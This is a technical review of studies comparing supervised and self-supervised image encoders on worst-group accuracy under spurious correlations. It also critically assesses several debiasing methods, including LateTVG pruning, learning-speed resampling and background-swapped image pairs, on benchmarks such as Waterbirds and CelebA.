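| Correlation of 0.25 to 0.75 on CdSprites | Neither | Tested |
| Enough minority images to teach the core feature | Supervised | Inferred; no comparison varies their number alone |
| Labels ignore a feature needed later | Self-supervised, 70.1% to 44.3% | Tested without a spurious correlation |
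| Core feature noisier than the spurious one | Probably self-supervised | Harm to supervised encoders tested; comparison inferred |
| Very few labelled images per class | Self-supervised, 30.8% to 26.3% | Tested without a spurious correlation |
| Augmentation destroys the core feature | Supervised | Tested on shuffled images; inferred for small objects such as birds |

Correlation strength is the best-supported explanation, because Shi and colleagues varied it while keeping the rest of the set-up the same. It explains their synthetic results and is compatible with the supervised encoders' leads on CelebA and MetaShift, where minority images exist. It doesn't explain why those leads differ so much in size, or why self-supervised encoders should fall behind there when both kinds of encoder learned CdSprites perfectly at a correlation strength of 0.75. Augmentation and dataset size are the most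 likely reasons, but both are still inferences for these datasets.

*Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (2025) still describes how, and at what stage of training, self-supervised models begin to overfit to shortcuts as a largely unanswered question. A first step that takes little compute would be to train both kinds of encoder on CdSprites at correlations of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. This would show at which correlation the supervised encoder begins to lose shape information, and whether the self-supervised encoders lose any of it first.

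## Does the difference remain after pretraining on large datasets?

People who need an image classifier usually adapt an encoder pretrained on ImageNet or a much larger dataset, and rarely train one from scratch on a few thousand images. This changes the question because the known correlation, in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water, is then only in the downstream dataset and not in the pretraining data.

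Supervised pretraining on ImageNet also differs from the supervised training in the from-scratch comparison, where the encoder learned from labels for the same task that the probe later tested. A supervised ImageNet encoder learns from 1,000 object labels, none of which concerns, for example, hair colour.

How the encoder is used determines whether the downstream correlation can affect the model. If the encoder is frozen and the probe is trained on balanced data, no part of the model is trained on the correlation. A probe trained on biased data can learn it. Fine-tuning also trains the encoder on the downstream images, so it can change the representation too. Zero-shot use involves no downstream training, but it requires an encoder that has also learned to match images with text.

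Broad datasets also contain spurious correlations. Hamidieh and colleagues trained SimSiam on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes for which networks rely heavily on an object's surroundings, and fitted a linear classifier on a balanced subset. The classifier scored 79.5% on intact test images. It still scored 53.5% when they covered the object and the box around it with a flat colour, although guessing would give about 7%.

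### Frozen ImageNet encoders

Hamidieh and colleagues also fitted linear probes on ready-made ResNet-50 encoders. Three had learned from ImageNet, one with labels and two without. The fourth was CLIP, whose training on captioned images was neither label-free nor matched to the others. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Supervised | SimCLR | SimSiam | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.4% | 87.2% | 84.4% | 87.2% |
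| Colored MNIST | 85.4% | 85.5% | 86.4% | 88.9% |
| MetaShift | 83.1% | 79.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
| Waterbirds | 84.3% | 78.8% | 79.3% | 81.1% |

The difference between the supervised encoder and SimSiam changes sign on three of the four datasets when the encoders are pretrained instead of trained from scratch. After pretraining, the supervised encoder trails SimSiam by 5.0 points on CelebA and 1.0 on Colored MNIST, and leads by 5.0 on Waterbirds. It still leads on MetaShift, but by 13.6 points instead of 41.2.

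CelebA allows the most direct comparison between training from scratch and pretraining on ImageNet, because the encoders were ResNet-50s in both cases. SimSiam scores 6.9 points higher when pretrained on ImageNet than when trained on CelebA. The supervised encoder scores 2.3 points lower with ImageNet pretraining, which uses object labels instead of hair labels. Much of its lead when trained on CelebA may therefore have come from having labels for the task it was tested on.

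The MetaShift result casts further doubt on the score of 83.5% for supervised training from scratch. ImageNet's classes include more than 100 dog breeds, yet the supervised ImageNet encoder is no better at telling cats from dogs than a smaller network supposedly trained on a couple of thousand photographs.

None of these differences is very precise. If the worst CelebA group is blond men, SimCLR's 7.8-point lead over the supervised encoder is 14 of 180 images, or about twice its standard error. The supervised lead on Waterbirds is a little more than twice its standard error. The comparison includes no average accuracies or repeated runs.

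The choice of probe matters about as much as the choice of encoder. With a frozen, supervised ImageNet ResNet-50, Izmailov and colleagues obtained 88.2% on Waterbirds, 4 points above the figure in the table, and Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 73.1% on CelebA, 6 points below the table's figure for that dataset. Both studies fitted the new layer on held-out validation images, whereas Hamidieh and colleagues used images from the training split.

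### Do ImageNet's bird labels explain the Waterbirds result?

The supervised encoder outperforms both self-supervised encoders on Waterbirds and MetaShift, where its ImageNet labels overlap with the task. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include dozens of kinds of bird, as well as dogs and several kinds of cat. They include no hair colours or handwritten digits, and the supervised encoder outperforms neither self-supervised encoder on CelebA or Colored MNIST.

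The difference might arise because the supervised encoders were trained to tell kinds of birds apart, such as pelicans and jays. The presence of birds in the training set can't explain it, since the self-supervised encoders were trained on the same bird photographs. Confusing a pelican with a jay increases a supervised encoder's loss, while SimCLR would push the representations of two pelicans apart as readily as those of a pelican and a jay.

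Four datasets are too few to establish this, but the fine-tuning experiments of Izmailov and colleagues (2022) fit the same pattern. They started ResNet-50s from random weights, from supervised ImageNet weights, and from three sets of self-supervised ImageNet weights. They then trained each network with labels on the biased downstream data and refitted its last layer:

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMoW | Chest X-rays |
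|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 86 | 28 | 69 |
| Supervised | 94 | 88 | 44 | 73 |
| DINO | 89 | 89 | 40 | 74 |
| SimCLR | 85 | 89 | 41 | 72 |
| Barlow Twins | 88 | 87 | 45 | 68 |

The first three columns show worst-group accuracy in per cent. The groups in FMoW are regions of the world. The X-ray task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The X-ray column shows the worst group's area under the ROC curve, multiplied by 100. This is the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50.

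Izmailov and colleagues concluded that supervised pretraining was preferable but that contrastive methods were highly competitive. I would limit the supervised advantage to Waterbirds, where the lead is a clear 5 to 9 points. Waterbirds is also the only one of the four datasets whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's. On CelebA, FMoW and the X-rays, the best of the three self-supervised encoders is one point ahead of the supervised one, which is effectively a tie given rounding and the selection of the best of three.

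Even that lead is uncertain, because elsewhere the same study reports 91.1% and 92.9% on Waterbirds for a supervised ImageNet ResNet-50 after fine-tuning and refitting. With the lower figure, the lead over DINO would be only 2 points.

On CelebA, the starting weights hardly matter, and even random weights come within 3 points of the best. Every network in this experiment was then trained on the hair labels of more than 160,000 portraits, which apparently made up for most of what its pretraining lacked. The result therefore doesn't measure how well self-supervised features work on their own, as was also true of the DINO network in the whitening tests.

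A direct test of the bird-label explanation would be to merge ImageNet's bird classes into one, pretrain the supervised encoder again, and check whether it still leads on Waterbirds. Only the labels would change, so SimCLR and SimSiam, which don't use labels, would not need retraining.

### Architecture and general accuracy

Izmailov and colleagues also fine-tuned 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of FMoW and the X-rays. The models included convolutional networks and vision transformers, with supervised, contrastive and masked-autoencoder pretraining. They compared each model's average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, with its worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer.

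On Waterbirds and CelebA, average and worst-group accuracy had an almost linear relationship ($r^2$ rounds to 1.0). Each extra point of average accuracy went with about 4 extra points on the worst group. The fit was looser on FMoW ($r^2=0.8$) and poor on the X-rays ($r^2=0.2$). This suggests that, for the two standard benchmarks, pretraining affects the worst group mainly by making the model better in general. But the models range from very weak to very strong, so even with a good fit, two models with similar average accuracy can differ by a few points on the worst group for other reasons.

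They saw no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Their best results came from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k. ConvNeXt Large, which was also trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, and ConvNeXt Small reached 50.6% on FMoW. On CelebA and FMoW, these models improved on a supervised ResNet-50 by more than any self-supervised method improved on supervised pretraining in the table above. Comparing a large encoder trained one way with a small encoder trained the other way would therefore show little about the effect of labels.

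### DINOv2 against a supervised transformer

DINOv2 is a self-supervised vision transformer that learned from a much larger image collection than ImageNet's 1,000-class set. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, compared it with a supervised ImageNet transformer and with CLIP. Their main subject is how to attach reliable uncertainty estimates to predictions, but they also report worst-group accuracy. They froze each encoder and fitted five kinds of linear classifier, four of them designed to help rare groups. The best classifier for each encoder scored:

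| Frozen encoder | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 94.9% | 84.6% |
| Supervised, ViT-B/16 | 87.7% | 87.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 83.8% | 90.5% |

The self-supervised encoder is 7.2 points ahead on Waterbirds and 2.8 points behind on CelebA, the reverse of the pattern for the ImageNet ResNets. The Waterbirds lead is well above the standard deviation across training seeds, which never exceeded 2.7 points. The CelebA difference is about that size and depends on accuracy for about 280 blond men, if they are the worst group.

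DINOv2 reached 94.9%, so an encoder can represent these birds very well without bird labels. Labels could still explain the supervised ResNet-50's advantage on the same images, because DINOv2 also had more and different training data and divides each picture into smaller patches. (The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels, so CLIP's patches are the largest of the three.) Any of these differences could help with a small bird.

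With an ordinary classifier fitted on the biased training split, the same frozen DINOv2 encoder still reaches 84% on Waterbirds, the highest score for ordinary classifiers in the study. On CelebA, it falls to 20.3% and the supervised transformer falls to 26.3%. Using a different linear classifier raises DINOv2's CelebA score by 64 points. Someone who tested only ordinary classifiers might wrongly conclude that neither encoder represents the hair colour of blond men.

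Octadion and colleagues used a deliberately simple set-up and their own pooled evaluation data, and their ResNet-50 scores are below published ones, so the ranking in their table is more useful than the exact scores. Each score is slightly inflated because they picked the best of five classifiers by its score on the evaluation data.

### Four ways to use CLIP and SigLIP 2

SigLIP 2 learns from images and text, as CLIP does, but with a different loss. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested both on Waterbirds with ViT-B/16 encoders. Their main contribution is a method for making such encoders ignore backgrounds, but their baselines show how much the worst-group score depends on the way the encoder is used:

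| Use | CLIP, 95% match | CLIP, 100% match | SigLIP 2, 95% match | SigLIP 2, 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3% | 51.3% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Frozen encoder, biased probe | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuning on biased data | 72.6% | 23.8% | 70.3% | 19.4% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced data | 91.3% | – | 92.2% | – |

Zero-shot scores don't depend on how often bird and background match in the training images, because the classifier doesn't use those images. It compares a picture's representation with those of two short texts, each naming one class, and picks the class whose text is closer.

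The low zero-shot scores can't come from the Waterbirds correlation, but they may come from similar correlations in the web images that the encoders learned from, or from the texts. A text with the word "waterbird" could match a landbird in front of a lake because the word contains "water". The 91.3% after refitting shows that most of the information about the bird is available, so zero-shot accuracy is a poor measure of what an image encoder has kept.

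When the background matches the bird in every training image, both the biased probe and fine-tuning have worst-group accuracy below 25%, far worse than guessing, so large-scale pretraining gives little protection. When the background matches in 95% of images, there are enough minority images for fine-tuning to improve on the biased probe, by 11 points for CLIP but only 3 for SigLIP 2.

The ranking of the methods changes with the task. Zaazou and Thomas also pasted people into kitchens and construction sites so that gender matched the setting in 95% of the training images. On this task, CLIP scored 48.3% zero-shot but only 23.4% with a biased probe, and SigLIP 2 scored 64.2% and 32.3%. Refitting on balanced data was again the best of the four uses, at 66.8% for CLIP and 71.4% for SigLIP 2. Zero-shot use is no easier on real photographs. On CounterAnimal, which shows animals in usual and unusual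 surroundings, SigLIP 2 scored 36.3% on its worst group when distinguishing bramblings from bulbuls, two kinds of songbird.

CLIP's balanced Waterbirds scores also differ between studies: 81.1% with a ResNet-50, 83.8% with ViT-B/32 and 91.3% with ViT-B/16. This 10-point range within one pretraining method is larger than the gap between DINOv2 and the supervised transformer. The studies may also differ in their training datasets and fitting procedures.

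### Is the background easier to separate in some encoders?

Zaazou and Thomas made one more comparison that includes both supervised and self-supervised encoders. They pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds and asked how closely the representation of the whole scene, $v_{a,b}$, points in the same direction as the sum of the representations of the object, $v_a$, and the background, $v_b$:

$$S=\mathrm{sim}(v_{a,b},\;v_a+v_b)$$

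Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. Over 300,000 scenes, the average for base-sized transformers was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 to 0.75 for two supervised encoders, 0.73 for a masked autoencoder and 0.66 for DINOv2. These averages suggest that CLIP and SigLIP 2 still represent the background strongly, which may account for many of their errors.

The score is hard to interpret because it also rises when an encoder gives all images similar representations. If every pair of images had a cosine similarity of 0.7, $S$ would be 0.76. An encoder with a high score can also still be useful. If its representation of an image is the sum of an object part and a background part, a linear probe can learn to ignore the background, which is consistent with SigLIP 2's 92.2% after refitting.

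### The missing comparison

*DINOv3* (2025) describes DINOv2's successor, which also learns only from images. With a linear probe trained on ImageNet, its largest version reaches 88.4% average accuracy, compared with 87.3% for DINOv2 and 89.1% for SigLIP 2. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions and against varied backgrounds, it reaches 79.0%, compared with 66.4% for DINOv2 and 78.6% for SigLIP 2.

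DINOv3's gain over DINOv2 on ObjectNet suggests that it depends less on familiar surroundings, but average accuracy can hide low accuracy on one group. The nearly linear relationship between average and worst-group accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it was found for accuracy on the downstream task itself, not on ObjectNet. None of the studies described here reports DINOv3's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or CelebA.

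None of these studies trains a current self-supervised method and a supervised network on the same large dataset and compares their worst-group accuracy. The matched comparisons all use ImageNet and methods from around 2020 and 2021, namely SimCLR, SimSiam, Barlow Twins and the original DINO. Comparing DINOv2 with a supervised ImageNet transformer is useful for choosing between the two models, but it doesn't show what effect labels have.

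Research on spurious correlations rarely fills this gap because it usually holds the pretraining fixed and varies what comes afterwards. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) still starts its image experiments from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. With ordinary fine-tuning and no refitting, it reports worst-group accuracy of 62.6% on Waterbirds, close to what Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019, and 47.7% on CelebA.

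## Which changes to self-supervised training help the worst group?

If a spurious correlation comes from unequal groups, an obvious remedy is to equalize them before self-supervised training. Hamidieh and colleagues tried this with SimSiam in three ways. Downsampling discards images until every group is the size of the smallest. Upsampling repeats images until every group is the size of the largest. The third method, which they call balancing, resamples the training images to match the group sizes in the validation data. As in their main comparison, the encoders started from random weights and the probe sets were balanced.

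The table shows how many percentage points each strategy added to worst-group accuracy, compared with training on the original images:

| Dataset | Balancing | Downsampling | Upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | −1.7 | +0.3 | +4.1 |
| Colored MNIST | −8.7 | −10.6 | −5.3 |
| MetaShift | −3.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | −8.3 | −14.4 | −19.4 |
| Waterbirds | +3.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

No strategy improves worst-group accuracy on every dataset, and all three lower it on Colored MNIST and Spurious CIFAR-10. The SimSiam baseline's reported spread is 2.3 points on MetaShift and 8.9 on Spurious CIFAR-10, so several of the differences in accuracy could be noise, though a 19-point loss probably isn't.

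Downsampling CelebA to equal group sizes leaves only 5,548 portraits, about 3% of the training split, yet SimSiam's worst-group accuracy was about the same as with the full split (+0.3 points). Either equal groups made up for the lost data, or SimSiam learns little about hair from the other 97%. Training an encoder on 5,548 portraits with the original correlation would show which explanation is right.

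### Why equal groups are not enough

Resampling changes how often the encoder trains on a photograph, but not what a crop of that photograph contains. If crops tend to keep the lake and lose the bird, making the groups equal in size doesn't change that. The four-group calculation on the augmentation graph used equal groups, and the background still ranked above the class whenever spurious connectivity was higher than invariant connectivity.

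I think that calculation explains only part of the resampling results, which Hamidieh and colleagues regard as analogous to it. In the earlier example, going from a 95% match to equal groups raised the eigenvalue that matters for the minority groups from 0.10 to 0.42. That should make the class easier to learn, even if the background is still learned first. The theory doesn't explain why accuracy fell by 5 to 19 points.

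The losses more likely occur because downsampling leaves fewer images and upsampling repeats some images many times. On Waterbirds, for instance, upsampling makes each photograph of a waterbird on land appear about 62 times as often, which makes those photographs easier to memorise.

### Pruning the late layers

Hamidieh and colleagues proposed a method that uses no group labels during self-supervised training. They call it LateTVG, for *late-layer transformation-based view generation*. It changes the encoder that processes one of the two views:

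1. Augment an image twice at random, as usual.
2. Copy the encoder and set the smallest weights in the copy's late layers to zero. This is called magnitude pruning.
3. Pass one view through the full encoder and the other through the pruned copy.
4. Apply the usual self-supervised loss to the two outputs and update the full encoder.
5. Prune a new copy of the updated encoder and repeat.

Only the full encoder is kept after training. Pruning is quick compared with a training step, so it adds little to the training time. The pruning rates tested ranged from 50% to 95%, but it is unclear whether these are the shares of weights removed, as stated in the text, or kept, as in the formula.

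A feature that depends on pruned weights appears in only one of the two outputs, so it cannot help to match them. Training should therefore favour features that survive pruning. Hamidieh and colleagues also suggest that pruning makes a network "forget" minority images first, as earlier work found in supervised networks. This would raise the loss on those images and increase their influence on training.

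The method can help the worst group only if the late layers hold more of the spurious feature than of the core one. *Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations*, a 2022 workshop paper, estimated how much information each layer of a SimSiam encoder contains about the class and about the spurious feature. It found that the later layers disproportionately represented the spurious feature, while the core feature was represented throughout.

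This evidence is weaker than it seems because it depends on the same unreliable estimates of mutual information as before. On Colored MNIST, pruning raised the estimated information about colour from almost zero to about 0.9, but a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting colour fell from 86% to about 82%.

Pruning did not remove background information on Waterbirds either. A linear classifier could identify the background with 87% accuracy without pruning and 82% to 90% with pruning, depending on the setting. Magnitude pruning removes small weights, but a strong background feature may depend on large ones.

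The workshop paper also reports that replacing the late layers' weights with random ones raised worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST from 37.6% to 42.4% but lowered it on MetaShift from 27.7% to 18.6%. The 2024 paper uses only pruning.

### An impossible score

The 2024 paper reports large gains for LateTVG with SimSiam. The last column of the table averages the five best pruning settings, while the two before it are the paper's headline scores:

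| Dataset | SimSiam, worst group | LateTVG, worst group | LateTVG, average accuracy | LateTVG, worst group, mean of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 83.1% | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 80.7% | 83.1% | 80.6% | 77.2% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 79.6% | 70.1% | 60.3% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 61.4% | 76.1% | 54.6% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 56.3% | 54.8% | 51.9% |

On Colored MNIST, MetaShift and Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy is higher than average accuracy. This is impossible for one model on one test set, because average accuracy is a weighted mean of the group accuracies and can't be lower than the lowest of them.

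The average and worst-group columns for MetaShift must come from different models or different test data, or contain a mistake. Choosing the best setting separately for each column would not explain an average below the worst-group accuracy. A setting with 79.6% on its worst group must average at least 79.6%, so the best average would be at least that high.

The MetaShift score of 79.6% also conflicts with the top-five result, for which the paper gives a mean of 60.3% and a spread of 0.97 points. The best setting should be among the top five, but even if the spread is a standard error, the highest of those five scores can be no more than about 64%. I would therefore disregard the 79.6%.

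The top-five means are a safer guide. By that measure, the gain is 18 points on MetaShift, 11 on Spurious CIFAR-10 and about 4 each on CelebA and Waterbirds, with a loss of 3.5 on Colored MNIST. These estimates are probably still too high, because they come from the best 5 of at least 15 settings, while plain SimSiam had no such settings to choose from. If 15 equally good encoders varied as much as the Waterbirds baseline, by 1.8 points, the mean of the five highest scores would be about 2 points above the mean of all 15, or roughly half the gain on Waterbirds.

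In the 2022 experiments, every version of the method lowered worst-group accuracy on MetaShift, and even the best version reduced it from 27.7% to 20.3%. The workshop paper suggested that indoor and outdoor settings might be harder to recognise than cats and dogs, which would violate the method's assumptions. Two years later, the newer paper reports its largest gain of the five datasets on MetaShift and does not explain the reversal.

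The SimCLR results give better support. LateTVG raised SimCLR's worst-group accuracy on all five datasets, by 2 to 14 points. The gain on Spurious CIFAR-10 was only 3.9 points, compared with 18 for SimSiam in the headline scores.

Hamidieh and colleagues also report that LateTVG has higher worst-group accuracy than the supervised encoder on CelebA, 83.1% to 81.7%. If the worst group is blond men, the difference is two or three of 180 images. LateTVG's top-five mean is level with the supervised score. On Colored MNIST, even LateTVG's headline score closes only 17% of the gap to the supervised encoder.

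### Does pruning reduce spurious connectivity?

Hamidieh and colleagues also repeated their connectivity test with classifiers fitted on the SimSiam representations instead of CLIP features. LateTVG lowered spurious connectivity and raised invariant connectivity on all four datasets they tested:

| Dataset | Spurious, SimSiam | Spurious, LateTVG | Invariant, SimSiam | Invariant, LateTVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
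| CelebA | 18.9% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 17.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 37.3% | 34.8% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| MetaShift | 28.6% | 27.3% | 21.4% | 27.3% |
| Waterbirds | 44.9% | 44.6% | 9.4% | 13.5% |

Invariant connectivity ends up higher than spurious connectivity only on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the classifiers still misclassify 44.6% of images when the two groups share a background and differ only in the type of bird. Guessing between two equally large groups would give an error of 50%, so the encoder still seems to represent very little about birds.

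These measurements also provide little evidence about how the method works, because lower spurious connectivity means that a linear classifier can predict the class more easily, which is close to what the probe's accuracy already measures.

The Hard ImageNet experiment also gives weak support. With the object and its surrounding box covered, accuracy fell from 53.5% for SimSiam to between 42.4% and 51.1% for LateTVG, which the paper takes as a sign that the encoder relies less on surroundings. Most of this drop is a general loss of accuracy, because accuracy on intact images also fell, from 79.5% to between 68.4% and 78.0%. The difference between intact and covered images was 26.0 points for SimSiam and 25.9 to 27.1 points for LateTVG.

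The paper also tested probes fitted on unbalanced MetaShift data, varying the share of minority images. LateTVG beat plain SimSiam except when minority images were extremely rare. This would be useful in practice, because balancing a probe set requires knowing the spurious feature. The paper contrasts this result with last-layer retraining of supervised networks, which needs balanced data, but it did not test a supervised encoder the same way. It reports these results only for MetaShift, whose headline score is the least credible.

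### Drawing slow images more often

Zhu and colleagues also use resampling, but without group labels. They found that SimCLR learns images that fit the spurious correlation sooner than images that break it, so their method samples an image more often when the encoder is slow to learn it.

For each image $i$, the method measures the similarity between the outputs for two augmented views. It smooths this value over training epochs to get a learning speed $s_i$. After a warm-up period, it gives each image a weight and draws images in proportion to their weights:

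$$h(s_i)=\max\bigl(0,\;s^*-\gamma(s_i-s^*)\bigr),\qquad \pi_i=\frac{h(s_i)}{\sum_j h(s_j)}$$

The threshold $s^*$ is a chosen percentile of all the learning speeds, usually a low one, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $s^*=0.6$ and $\gamma=2$, an image with a similarity of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8 and one with 0.7 gets 0.4, so the method draws the slower image twice as often. Images at 0.9 or above get a weight of zero, but they can return later because the method recomputes every similarity at each epoch.

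On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with a 95% correlation, the method raised accuracy by 3.9 points for SimCLR, 3.7 for Barlow Twins, 2.8 for SimSiam and 1.9 for DINO. It helped all four at every correlation strength, with gains of 1.0 to 3.9 points across the 16 comparisons. This consistency is stronger evidence that the method works than any single gain. Still, switching from SimCLR to DINO helped more than adding the method to SimCLR.

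The gains on real photographs are smaller. On CelebA, recall for blond men (the share classified correctly, and so the group's accuracy) rose from 37.2% to 38.9%. That is three more correct out of 180 test images. For older patients in the chest X-rays, recall rose from 31.6% to 34.8% and precision from 37.4% to 40.0%.

Zhu and colleagues also made a version of the X-ray data with spurious correlations with both age and gender. On this version, the method improved recall by 1.4 points for men but by only 0.2 points for older patients.

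All these scores come from probes fitted on biased data, so the gains may not mean the encoders contain more information. The new sampling may instead give the core feature more variance, which makes it easier for a biased probe to use. Whitening the original representation might produce some of the same gain. Fitting probes on balanced data for both encoders would test whether the new one contains more information.

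Learning speed is also an imperfect proxy for group membership. Blurred or unusual photographs may be slow to learn too, and the method would sample them more often whether or not they break the correlation.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method beats the supervised method Just Train Twice. The order of the quoted scores is unclear, but in the more plausible order, their method leads by 48.0% to 42.2% at a 95% correlation and trails by half a percentage point at 99.5%.

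### A deliberately biased second encoder

Park, Jung and colleagues presented *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization* at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2024. They make one encoder more biased and use its mistakes to find the minority images.

Their starting point is that spurious correlations lower a representation's *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions along which it varies appreciably. They exaggerate this in a second encoder by adding a term to SimCLR's loss:

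$$\ell_{\text{reg}}=-\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2$$

$C_{ij}$ is the correlation between outputs $i$ and $j$. The term rewards the encoder for making its outputs copies of one another, so they can represent only a few features. In the experiments, this encoder kept the spurious feature and lost much of the core feature.

They then use class labels to fit a linear classifier on the biased encoder and collect the training images it misclassifies. Finally, they fit a probe on an ordinary SimCLR encoder, giving those images extra weight. The ordinary encoder's self-supervised training does not change, so any gain comes from the probe.

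The scores below are accuracies on images whose spurious feature does not match the class. UTKFace is a collection of face photographs, and the spurious feature is in brackets:

| Method | UTKFace, gender (age) | UTKFace, race (gender) | CelebA, heavy make-up (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary training | 45.4% | 65.7% | 54.2% |
| SimSiam, ordinary probe | 28.2% | 48.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, ordinary probe | 36.4% | 56.3% | 46.9% |
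| SimCLR, extra weight on its own probe's errors | 53.0% | 58.3% | 50.1% |
| SimCLR, extra weight on the biased encoder's errors | 59.5% | 63.7% | 58.4% |
| Just Train Twice (supervised) | 63.8% | 71.2% | 62.4% |

Weighting the images differently raised SimCLR's accuracy on the first task by 23 points, with no change to the encoder. Most of that gain came from reweighting the images the ordinary probe misclassified. Using the biased encoder added a further 5 to 8 points on each task, but it requires training a second network.

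With ordinary probes, the supervised network leads SimCLR by 7 to 9 points and SimSiam by 14 to 17. Just Train Twice, which applies a similar correction to a supervised network, is still 4 to 8 points ahead of the corrected SimCLR probe. That comparison isn't exact, because Just Train Twice retrains the whole network while the SimCLR correction refits only the last layer. All these networks started from ImageNet weights.

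Self-supervision did better when labels were scarce. With labels for only 10% of the CelebA images, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the whole SimCLR network with the extra weights and reached 60.5% on the make-up task, compared with 51.5% for Just Train Twice. However, they chose models by accuracy on the test images, so the scores for their own method are somewhat too high.

### Batches that share a background

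SimCLR compares each image with the others in its batch. If all of them show similar lakes, the encoder cannot use the lake to tell them apart and has to use something else. Robinson and colleagues' result on suppression follows the same logic, since the best solution leaves out any feature that is constant across the images being compared.

*On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, tries to build such batches without knowing the background. It treats each image as its own class. It then trains a variational autoencoder to infer a hidden factor $s$, meant to capture whatever is irrelevant to what the image shows. For a given $s$, the method calculates how likely each image $x_j$ is to be its source:

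$$p(x_j\mid s)=\frac{p(s\mid x_j)}{\sum_i p(s\mid x_i)}$$

The list of these probabilities is the image's *balancing score*. In statistics, researchers use balancing scores to match comparable patients in studies without random assignment. The method draws one image at random and fills the rest of the batch with the images whose scores are closest to that image's score. The rest of the training stays the same.

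An appendix reports the results on Waterbirds:

| Method | Average, random batches | Average, matched batches | Worst group, random batches | Worst group, matched batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 76.2% | 78.0% | 19.2% | 24.9% |
| Masked autoencoder | 74.9% | 77.2% | 17.6% | 22.1% |

The worst group gains more than the average, which is the desired result. But its accuracy of 24.9% is still far below the 50% expected from guessing, and 53 points below the average. Without a balanced probe, it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the encoder. On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST whose test images reverse the colours, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 12.7% to 23.5%, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

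Some of the gain may be a general improvement in accuracy. SimCLR's accuracy also rose by about 3 points with matched batches on 100 ImageNet classes, a test with no designed spurious correlation.

The main risk is that $s$ captures the wrong feature. If it described the bird instead of the background, each batch would contain similar birds, and training would push the encoder to ignore the bird. The researchers acknowledge that the result depends on a strong assumption about how $s$ is distributed and that they have not proved their model identifies the spurious feature.

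The proof that perfect matching makes $s$ independent of the image's identity is also flawed, because it ends by showing that the two are related as they were in the original data, which is not independence. The informal argument is sounder, because a factor that is constant within a batch can't distinguish the images in it. Matching also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of images.

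### The same bird on new backgrounds

Yadav and colleagues (2026) change the image pairs used to train SimCLR. An object detector finds the bird from its class name, a second model traces its outline, and an image generator fills in a new background. They make four versions of each Waterbirds photograph, one each with an ocean, lake, mountain and forest background. SimCLR's loss then pulls together the representations of two versions of the same bird.

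This addresses the cause that resampling leaves alone, because it links water and land, which ordinary crops rarely do. If an image has versions on two water and two land backgrounds, two different versions chosen at random have the same type of background one time in three. This gives the water-or-land feature an eigenvalue of −0.33 in the augmentation graph, compared with 0.70 in the earlier example. Keeping that feature would not reduce the spectral loss, while the bird feature would have an eigenvalue close to 1. SimCLR uses a different loss, but the effect should be similar.

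The published experiment doesn't test this cleanly. The network starts from ImageNet weights, trains on the pairs for 10 epochs, and then trains on class labels for 6 more. Four of those use group DRO. The worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were:

| Training | Worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 70.8% |
| Full method | 92.5% |
| Without the self-supervised stage | 89.6% |
| Without the two balanced warm-up epochs before group DRO | 87.7% |
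| Without lower learning rates for earlier layers | 85.8% |
| Group DRO on the original images | 91.6% |
| Last-layer retraining on the original images | 92.3% |

The self-supervised stage adds 2.9 points, less than the choice of learning rates does. The full method is 0.2 points ahead of last-layer retraining, which needs no generated images, but this lead is smaller than the variation between runs. Its lead is clearer on MetaShift, where it reaches 81.7%, compared with 72.8% for last-layer retraining and 78.3% for the best of the other methods.

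The paper's image counts also don't match its description. Adding two water and two land backgrounds should produce more than 2,000 images of waterbirds on land, because every waterbird photographed over water gets two land versions. The paper instead lists 280, exactly five times the original number, and every other group is also multiplied by five. If the researchers used the group labels behind these counts for group DRO, many images were in the wrong group during the second stage.

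### What each method has to know

The methods differ most in the information they require. The table also shows whether each study trained an ordinary supervised network on the same data:

| Method | Information used in training | Ordinary supervised baseline on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Group resampling | Class and spurious feature of every image | Yes, from random weights, but not on the resampled images |
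| LateTVG | None | Yes, from random weights |
| Learning-speed sampling | None | No; quotes scores for Just Train Twice |
| Low-rank method | Class labels, to find errors and fit the probe | Yes, from ImageNet weights |
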